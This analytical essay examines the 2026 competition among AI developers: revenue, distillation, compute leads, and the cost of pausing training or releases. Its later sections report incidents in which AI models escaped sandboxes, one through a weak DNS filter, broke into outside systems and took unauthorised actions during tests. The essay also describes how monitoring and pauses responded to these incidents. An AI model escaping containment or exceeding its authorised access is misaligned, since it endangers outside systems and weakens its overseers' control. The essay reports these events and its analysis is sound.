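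The commitments are also large compared with sales. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion falls due within twelve months, or 86% of the October run rate. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic must therefore keep growing or keep raising money. Selling less would save it little, because it can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in its main infrastructure contracts.

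Investors supply the rest. Anthropic raised $107 billion in November from its public offering and a private sale of shares, according to Pejic. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Together, these sums would cover the coming year's commitments three and a half times. A high share price makes it easier to pay for both chips and staff. Anthropic's shares were 45% above the offer price on December 4, so it could raise the same sum, or grant an engineer a stock award of the same value, with about 31% fewer shares than at the offer price.

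OpenAI's autumn shows that a company with large reserves can withstand a period of weak sales. Its revenue run rate was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and about 20% below its internal target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. It was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target, and it expected to burn $45 billion in cash during 2026. But it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate. While its sales were flat, it trained the unreleased model with the lowest pretraining loss it has ever published. A couple of bad months did not visibly slow OpenAI's research, though Pejic's argument that cash often translates directly into better models may hold over several years.

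Google is even less exposed, because search advertising and its cloud business can pay for its models. Losing AI customers to rivals does not cut off its compute, though it eventually could for OpenAI.

### Feedback and switching costs

Widespread use can also improve a product directly, because it reveals which tasks a model fails at and the developer can design training around those failures. But the company with the most users does not necessarily get this advantage in the most profitable work. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic excluded business customers' data from training by default, so more of the usable conversations came from ordinary users, even though large companies supplied much of the revenue. It is hard to tell from outside how much either kind of use improves a model, and this is the weakest link between a commercial lead and a technical one.

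Customers who build on a developer's tools find it harder to leave. A company that calls a model through an API can often switch by changing a few lines of code, though it must test its prompts again. A company that has built its agents around one developer's software would have to rebuild much more. In Marshall's survey, 52 of the 75 companies that used OpenAI's agent tools made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. If those choices last, OpenAI may have more loyal business customers even though it has fewer sales.

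Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in its filing, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. This shows that few big customers had left, but it doesn't show that they were locked in, because in a market growing that fast a customer can buy far more from Anthropic while also buying more from its rivals. Anthropic also depends on a handful of customers. The five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and 21% in the third quarter.

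### How closely sales follow quality

In December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 was beating its rivals on tests, and OpenAI had declared an internal "code red". Axios' *Why AI's winners won't be decided by benchmarks* still judged OpenAI the company to beat among consumers. Anthropic had little presence among consumers but was already the usual choice of many programmers. A year later Google had somewhat narrowed OpenAI's lead in consumer use, which suggests that a better product attracts ordinary users, but slowly. Google's control of search and Android phones probably helped too.

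Business sales seem to respond faster. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weak in practice. Users disliked three successive Opus models, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took first place on the Intelligence Index, but it came out with only a month of the quarter left. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' concerns about how long Fable retains their data, and a possible summer lull. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about another $600 million, according to Anthropic.

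OpenAI's revenue grew in the same months. TickerTrends (2026), a data vendor, estimated that OpenAI's revenue run rate rose by 13.4% in the four weeks from August 27, during which it released GPT-6 Astra (September 3). From October 2 to November 25, the run rate rose by only 1.9%. Customers seem to have responded to Astra within weeks, although the vendor's estimates are somewhat higher than the figures OpenAI gave investors.

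According to Forlini's summary, The Wall Street Journal attributed the autumn stall at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. This explanation is incomplete, because sales had stopped growing by early October, weeks before GPT-6.2 came out and soon after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 probably just failed to restart growth. Demand was also weak across the market. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that AI spending by businesses that use the payments company Ramp rose by just 1.65% in October.

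GPT-6.2 did not help sales, even though it roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index. One early tester said he "genuinely hated" parts of it and preferred Opus 5.5 for coding, though he praised its ability to operate a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra also did much worse than Fable 5.2 on the office and research tasks that Epoch's staff graded by hand. Buyers may be responding to the same weaknesses, in which case sales follow usefulness in ordinary work more closely than the index.

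Developers who use OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, can switch models almost at once. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was gaining share there about two weeks after its release. These customers are the easiest to win and lose, so share shifts faster on OpenRouter than in the market as a whole.

OpenAI's stall also gives a rough estimate of the revenue a developer loses by falling behind with customers. Its $50 billion run rate is 20% below target, so the target was about $62.5 billion. If OpenAI had expected to climb there steadily from the end of September, it lost about $1 billion in sales over the two months and will lose about another $1 billion each month the gap persists. Those lost sales are small compared with its annual cash burn, and the damage to its funding round may cost it more.

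### What a release gives away

To earn revenue from a model, a developer has to let other people use it, including its rivals, who learn from the release itself. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid most of the reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with similar scores on mathematics and programming. DeepSeek may well have started before o1 appeared, but after o1 every developer knew that the approach worked.

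Access also allows distillation. In the DeepSeek-R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen models in two ways. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's answers, using about 800,000 examples, it solved 73%. A rival may need far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 problems, with reasoning written by one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the same contest from 27% to 50%.

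These experiments probably tested distillation under the best conditions. The Qwen models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught them to use it. The teachers' full reasoning was also available to copy, whereas leading developers now usually hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary. A rival that has a weak pretrained model or sees only final answers should gain less.

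Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence of attempts to distill commercial models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day, which is faster than most paying customers react to a release.

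Anthropic's figures show how many exchanges the companies collected, but they don't measure how much the companies' models improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train small models on R1's answers, so they can hardly explain the strength of its main model. They could still have been valuable, since Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have supplied a substantial part of the data for a later training stage. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls on Chinese AI, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but it is the only party that could see the traffic.

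### When holding a model back lengthens a lead

Suppose that a developer finishes a new model and a rival wants to match it. The rival needs *u* months if it works unaided, or *c* months from the date of release if it can study and copy the model. The developer delays the release by *d* months. Its technical lead is then whichever is shorter:

lead = min(u, d + c)

A rival might need nine months to match a model unaided but five with access to it. Releasing the model immediately gives the developer a five-month lead, a two-month delay makes it seven, and a four-month delay makes it nine. A longer delay adds nothing, because the rival matches the model by itself after nine months. Waiting can extend the developer's lead by at most *u* − *c* months, the time that copying would have saved the rival.

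For a close competitor, that saving is small. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic and has its own methods, it will match Anthropic's current model in about two months whether or not it can use Claude. A developer that is far behind and relies on distillation has much more to lose from a delay. If Anthropic held back a model, Moonshot and MiniMax would have less to copy, but customers would mostly go to OpenAI and Google, which can offer them something nearly as good.

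Such a delay would not necessarily ruin a developer. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $5 billion a month between July and October, so two months without growth would leave it $10 billion lower than it would otherwise have been. That is about $800 million a month in lost sales, which a company with some $250 billion in cash and credit could absorb for a long time. A developer with smaller reserves would have to cut its compute sooner, and would then start losing the technical lead that the delay was meant to protect.

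A developer can also limit copying without giving up all the revenue. It can check who its customers are, hide the model's reasoning, or sell a smaller model distilled from the larger one. Each measure drives away some customers, as Fable's data-retention rules seem to have done, but probably fewer than selling nothing would.

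## Leading in compute

At the end of 2025, Google owned more AI chips than any other company, but OpenAI probably had access to more than any other AI developer. Anthropic, whose models topped the public rankings the following autumn, owned almost none. A lead in compute takes longer to build than a lead in models. It is also harder to tell which company leads in compute, because developers rent chips from their rivals.

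### Chips owned, rented and promised

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100 equivalents. It compares the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second with that of Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 2 × 10^15. Google's own AI chip, the TPUv7, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer was using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

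| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimated range for DeepMind's compute is so wide that DeepMind could have been first or third. Epoch AI knows most about OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

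How far Anthropic trails OpenAI in compute depends on the measure. Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's power capacity and 68% of its computing power, but its cloud bill for the year was 42% as large ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that the Amazon and Google chips it relies on may be cheaper than Nvidia's.

Ranking developers by compute owned rather than used would put OpenAI and Anthropic near the bottom. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendation systems. Meta owned about 2.3 million, more than OpenAI was using, and also divides them between its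 AI lab and its core business.

Promised compute is even harder to count, because an announcement includes all the capacity at once, even though a developer can't train a model on chips that have not arrived. Anthropic has leased more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for five years, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) projects that lenders will release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts will house the TPUs, and investors lent $15.2 billion for these centres before construction began.

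### The largest sites

In September 2026, the largest AI data centre was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene was third with 824 megawatts. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true order of the top two could easily be reversed.

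Colossus 2 was still first in November by computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New Carlisle was built around Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt. Epoch's projections for a finished Colossus 2 work out to about 1,190 per megawatt. At those rates, New Carlisle would have about 780,000 H100 equivalents and Colossus 2 about 1.1 million. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin ranks first by planned capacity, with 2,263 megawatts expected in 2028, and Colossus 2 ranks fifth.

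### Rivals as suppliers

Since May 2026, Anthropic has rented chips from a direct competitor, SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI, the maker of the Grok models, under the name SpaceXAI. SpaceX agreed to supply all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Anthropic's head of compute said the company would use Colossus for inference, the running of finished models, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (Business Insider, 2026). SpaceX kept part of Colossus 2 to train Grok 5.

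Moving those 300,000 H100 equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in Epoch's December figures raises Anthropic's total by a quarter and cuts SpaceXAI's by almost half, although a list of owners would stay the same.

Anthropic could lose these chips on short notice. Under the original terms, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports revised terms from Anthropic's October filing. There are now two agreements, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The parties can first give notice in January 2027 on one and in March on the other, so SpaceX could take back some of the chips by early April and the rest by the end of May. For comparison, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion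 a month, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Google has even closer ties to its competitors. It supplies Anthropic with TPUs, and it has promised to cover part of lenders' losses if Fluidstack, the firm that will lease the five new data centres for Anthropic, stops paying rent. It also has a cloud contract with OpenAI. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google rents chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can leave the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027. If Musk is right that Google wants more, DeepMind might soon be using any SpaceX chips that Anthropic gave up in order to slow down.

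### What the chips are used for

A developer can use the same chips to serve customers or to do research. In September, Anthropic used compute allocation as one of its three measurements of the pace of AI development. It published a snapshot of its own allocation and said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

Epoch's estimates for 2025 suggest that allocation can matter as much as total compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving customers, while Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year was about 870,000 H100 equivalents. Anthropic would have matched that by using 73% of its smaller fleet for research and training.

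Final training runs take up little of this capacity. If each H100 equivalent achieved 40% of its top speed, Anthropic's whole fleet of December 2025 could perform 10^26 operations in about 30 hours, or 60 hours if it trained with 16-bit numbers. In practice a developer uses only some of its chips for a run, over several weeks, but the fleet could still do well over a hundred runs of that size in a year.

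Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch sees the same pattern at other companies. A researcher with an idea for a better training method tries it on a small model, then on larger ones, and many ideas fail. A developer with more chips can test more of these ideas at once.

Developers also use compute to produce synthetic data, which is training material that existing models write or grade. Reinforcement learning needs compute too, because a model must attempt each task many times, and a single attempt at a long agent task can take hours.

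Ryan Greenblatt's model of research puts experiments and labour into one formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses:

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

- *L* is research labour, by people or AI.
- *K* is the compute available for research and development.

Doubling compute alone makes progress 1.37 times as fast, and doubling labour alone makes it 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both doubles the speed. OpenAI had 46% more total compute than Anthropic. If it had also had 46% more compute for research, with equal labour, its progress would have been about 19% faster. Better methods or better researchers could easily outweigh that advantage.

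Tadepalli uses the formula to challenge METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and this extra compute causes some of the acceleration. He estimates that AI's own share is below half. The exact share is uncertain because he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If he is right, a limit on research compute would slow a developer more than METR's figure implies.

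Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by having each company log the purpose of all its computing, then move chips from capabilities research to other work. In their hypothetical example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They concede that companies could game the basic version, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. A developer that slowed down this way would keep all its chips and could still earn money from them.

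### Smaller runs and better methods

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had usually been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with half the research compute would make software progress about 27% more slowly.

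Training a model takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that the Opus 4 models use about 450 billion weights per token and were trained on 60 times as many tokens, or 27 trillion. Training would then have taken 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13), or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

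Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, 1.7 × 10^25 operations this year would match a run of 10^26 last year. A developer with more compute can therefore afford to be somewhat behind in its methods:

months offset = 12 × ln(A) / ln(E)

- *A* is its compute advantage over a rival, such as 2 for twice as much.
- *E* is the yearly gain in efficiency.

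With twice the compute and a sixfold gain, this comes to 12 × 0.693 / 1.792, or 4.6 months. The developer with more compute could use methods nearly five months out of date and still train a model as good as its rival's.

Estimates of *E* vary widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, cites an earlier paper by Ho and others that found a threefold yearly gain in pretraining alone. Its own analysis, which includes later stages of training, gives a 16- to 60-fold yearly gain.

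| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations that match last year's 10^26 | Delay that twice the compute offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.0 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.0 months |

The highest estimates are probably too high for this purpose. They depend heavily on models such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. Later developers could match such models with far less compute even if the best methods had not improved 60-fold.

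Small developers may also gain less than these rates suggest, because some methods are only worthwhile in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient.

Efficiency might not keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as also driving algorithmic progress, and the time horizons of AI agents as growing in proportion to compute. The model excludes by design the case in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress through better software alone. If that case is realistic, a compute shortage would hurt a leading developer less than the paper predicts.

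### Why a 10^26 threshold can miss strong models

Anthropic's disclosure means some of the strongest models of 2026 were below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York law. Its figures include reinforcement learning, so the low totals are not the result of leaving out a stage of training.

There may be exceptions, though. Nesov says the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that a pretraining run that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. The threshold may therefore still cover Anthropic's best models while missing others that were close to the frontier when they came out.

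Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has already fallen outside the rules because they rely on the compute threshold alone. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

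A lower threshold would also go out of date. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. Legislators would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and each cut would cover more weak models from inefficient developers.

International agreements that monitor large computing clusters have the same problem. One commenter on backslashN's post concludes that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov thinks that depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it.

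### When the compute leader does not have the best model

Anthropic was third in compute at the end of 2025, but its Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's best model. DeepMind was probably second in compute, yet in early September Google's models ranked behind those of SpaceXAI, which had less than half of DeepMind's compute.

The compute estimates are nine to eleven months older than these rankings, and Anthropic was catching up in the meantime. Its compute spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending was almost 80% of that quarterly average. Google's recovery is also consistent with compute playing a role, since DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's strong results partly to having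 more of it.

SpaceX shows that a company can have more chips than it can use well. Its filing described its deal to rent chips to Anthropic as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A developer without a model that customers want may do better to rent its chips to a developer that has one, as SpaceX did.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, that 14-fold disadvantage is equivalent to about 18 months of progress, whereas Anthropic put the American lead in models at several months or more. Distillation may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. But comparing single sites gives only a rough idea of the total computing capacity Chinese companies can use.

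### How long a compute lead lasts

The top-ranked model changed every few weeks that autumn. The lead in compute changes more slowly, because large data centers take years to finish and chip leases run for years. The New Carlisle site should reach its planned size in 2028, and Anthropic's TPU leases last five years.

But a developer has to keep buying compute to stay ahead. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If a company with twice its rival's compute stopped adding chips while the rival grew at that rate, it would lose its lead in six months. If it tripled its compute every year instead, the lead would last more than two years. OpenAI has less than twice Anthropic's compute. If each company's compute grows as fast as its spending, Anthropic should catch up around April 2027, 16 months after Epoch's estimates.

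A lead in the size of a single data centre doesn't last as long. The size of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI lists sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among those that have held the record.

Money does not seem to be a major barrier to catching up. Anthropic announced its $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and outside investors lent nearly all of that sum against the company's promised payments. Google and the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed much of the debt. Both profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, so suppliers that want to sell chips can help a smaller company catch up.

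A pause in training would not by itself reduce a developer's compute, because chips ordered earlier would keep arriving. A company that stopped training for six months in 2027 could end the pause with more compute than it had at the start, but it would lack the results of the experiments it did not run. A pause limited to final training runs would interrupt less research, since most research compute goes to other work. The developer could lose compute later if investors lose confidence, SpaceX reclaims its chips, or the developer stops ordering new ones.

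For now, rivals can grow without a pausing developer's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest belonged to companies that could rent it out or build more. In Epoch's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% and grow a third faster than the industry each year would double their share in two and a half years and use about 80% within five. By then, the chips one developer declined would be a much larger share of what its rivals could buy.

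## What is lost when each kind of work is slowed

A developer that stops ordering chips keeps its lead in compute for months, but one that holds back a finished model can lose first place on the public tests within days. The table covers these and the other combinations, assuming the developer slows one activity for a month or two while its rivals carry on.

| Slowed activity | Benchmarks | Unreleased models | Agents | Deployment and revenue | Compute |
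|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Later: models already in development still come out | Later: the next pretrained model arrives late | Later: reinforcement learning can still improve existing models | Later: customers leave once rivals' models are better | Hardly at all: chips on order keep arriving |
| Reinforcement learning | Later: the next release is late or weaker | At once: new models stop improving | At once: models learn long tasks mainly at this stage | Later: existing products still sell | Hardly at all: the chips can do other work |
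| Internal use of a new model for research | Later, and slightly: older agents keep working | Later: the model exists, but its successor takes longer | At once, but only in research: the best agents can't help with it | Hardly at all: sales can go ahead | Hardly at all: chip orders don't depend on it |
| Public release | At once: most rankings cover public models | Hardly at all: researchers still have the model | At once in outside tests, hardly at all inside the company | Within weeks: some buyers switch to a better model | Later, and only if lost sales force cuts |
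| Product work | Hardly at all: the tests mostly measure the model | Hardly at all: other teams train the models | Later, and slightly: agents depend on the software around them | Later: customers miss new features | Hardly at all: the same orders stand |
| Compute purchases | Later: fewer experiments mean slower progress | Later, for the same reason | Later: fewer agents can run at once | Later, or at once if demand already exceeds capacity | Later: when the missing chips would have arrived |

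People who judge by public rankings will therefore probably overestimate what a developer loses by delaying a release and underestimate what it loses by delaying a training run.

### How much of a delay comes out of the lead

One can estimate the loss by multiplying the length of the delay by a pass-through, the share of the delay that turns into lost lead:

lead lost = q × d

- *d* is the length of the delay.
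- *q* is the pass-through. It is 0 if other work makes up for the whole delay, and 1 if every week of delay costs a week of lead.

If progress compounds, as in the earlier feedback model, *q* can be above 1 for a lead measured in points. A lead measured in months shrinks by more than the delay only if the delay causes further losses, such as having to throw away a half-finished training run or wait again with every new model.

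Nobody has measured *q* for a real developer, so any value is an assumption, but a rough calculation narrows the range for pretraining. Suppose a run would take 13 weeks and Anthropic starts it six weeks late. If its chip count grows as fast as its compute spending has, fourfold a year, it will have 17% more chips by then (4^(6/52) = 1.17). If research continues and pretraining methods become three times as efficient each year, the same chips will also get 14% more done (3^(6/52) = 1.14). The run then goes 1.33 times as fast and takes 9.8 weeks, so Anthropic finishes it 2.8 weeks late instead of six.

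That is a pass-through of just under 0.5, which is close to a best case because the run may not get its full share of the new chips and the research may slow down too. The table therefore assumes 0.6. Its other pass-through values are also assumptions.

| Lead | Assumed *q*, six-week pretraining delay | Lead lost | Assumed *q*, six-week release delay | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 0.6 | 3.6 weeks, some months later | 1 | 6 weeks, at once |
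| Unreleased models | 0.6 | 3.6 weeks | 0 | None |
| Agents, inside the company | 0.3 | 1.8 weeks | 0 | None |
| Deployment and revenue | 0.2 | 1.2 weeks | 0.5 | 3 weeks |
| Compute | 0 | None | 0 | None |

Agents get a lower value than unreleased models because much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning, which continues during a pretraining delay. A late release gets 0.5 for revenue because most customers keep paying for the older models while some go elsewhere. One could argue for 0.3 or 0.8 instead, but a release delay would still reduce sales more than a pretraining delay, which would do more to set back work inside the laboratory.

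### June: the US government withdraws two Anthropic models

In the first case of 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) identifies one of them as Fable 5.

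Customers lost access to finished models for 19 days, which had the same effect as a release delay, and Anthropic could still sell its older models. The withdrawal did no obvious damage to Anthropic's revenue, which grew 144% in the second quarter, when nearly all of the 19 days fell. But Fable 5 had been out for less than two weeks when it was withdrawn, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that had been on sale for six months would probably have cost much more.

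Any effect on rankings had disappeared by September 4, when Fable 5.1 ranked first on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI may have had little chance to take advantage of the gap, because the government also asked it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

### August: OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that on August 18 OpenAI announced it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a narrower pause, in which OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI also brought in monitoring tools that alert its safety teams within 30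 minutes of worrying activity and pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

OpenAI's public position improved during and just after the pause. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after the announcement, and took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its sales also rose, and demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). For a few weeks, a shortage of chips limited its sales more than the training pause did.

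OpenAI had presumably finished most of Astra's training before August 18, so any delay from the pause would have affected a later model. If the pass-through was 1, that model came out two weeks later than it otherwise would have, but there is not enough public data to confirm or rule this out.

### September 1: Anthropic discloses a partial pause

Anthropic then revealed that it had slowed some of its own work after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* gives the details:

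- Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of models it had not yet released, and for a short time its in-house tests as well.
- It suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.
- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers safeguard and security work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before going back to its old job.
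- Its product teams paused work on new features.

Nolan describes this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models, but Axios' account suggests that only the riskier part of that training stopped.

Anthropic kept its place. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and then Opus 5.5, released later that month, ranked first on the Intelligence Index. On Anthropic's private version of the ECI, the score of its best unreleased model rose six points between August and September, compared with a usual pace of about 2.4 points a month. Any slowdown the pause caused in Anthropic's research was too small to see in those scores, though Anthropic may have done most of the work on the September model before the pause.

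The evidence on product work is less clear. Nolan reports that the engineers started moving in April, but Anthropic's growth did not slow until the third quarter. Missing features would plausibly take a few months to hurt sales, so the pause in product work may have contributed to the slowdown, though weak models and price cuts are better-documented causes.

OpenAI did not visibly speed up either. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals, though Siddiqui thought agreement would be hard to reach. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, but the incidents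 are at least as likely to have caused them, and both companies may have been responding to the same pressure rather than to each other.

### September 20 to October 1: OpenAI stops again

On September 20 an OpenAI agent assigned to search for information used a gap in its sandbox to reach a public chatbot. The gap was a weak filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* says that the company's pause in training was its second in three months.

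This pause was shorter than the August one but covered more. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the API carried on as usual. Work resumed after 11 days, but OpenAI decided not to restart the affected training run and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task.

That decision could have caused a longer delay than the pause itself. If the abandoned run had been going for four weeks and OpenAI had to repeat all of it, the next model would be 39 days late after an 11-day pause, a pass-through of about 3.5. OpenAI has not said how far the run had got, and it may have saved much of the work by starting from an earlier version of the model.

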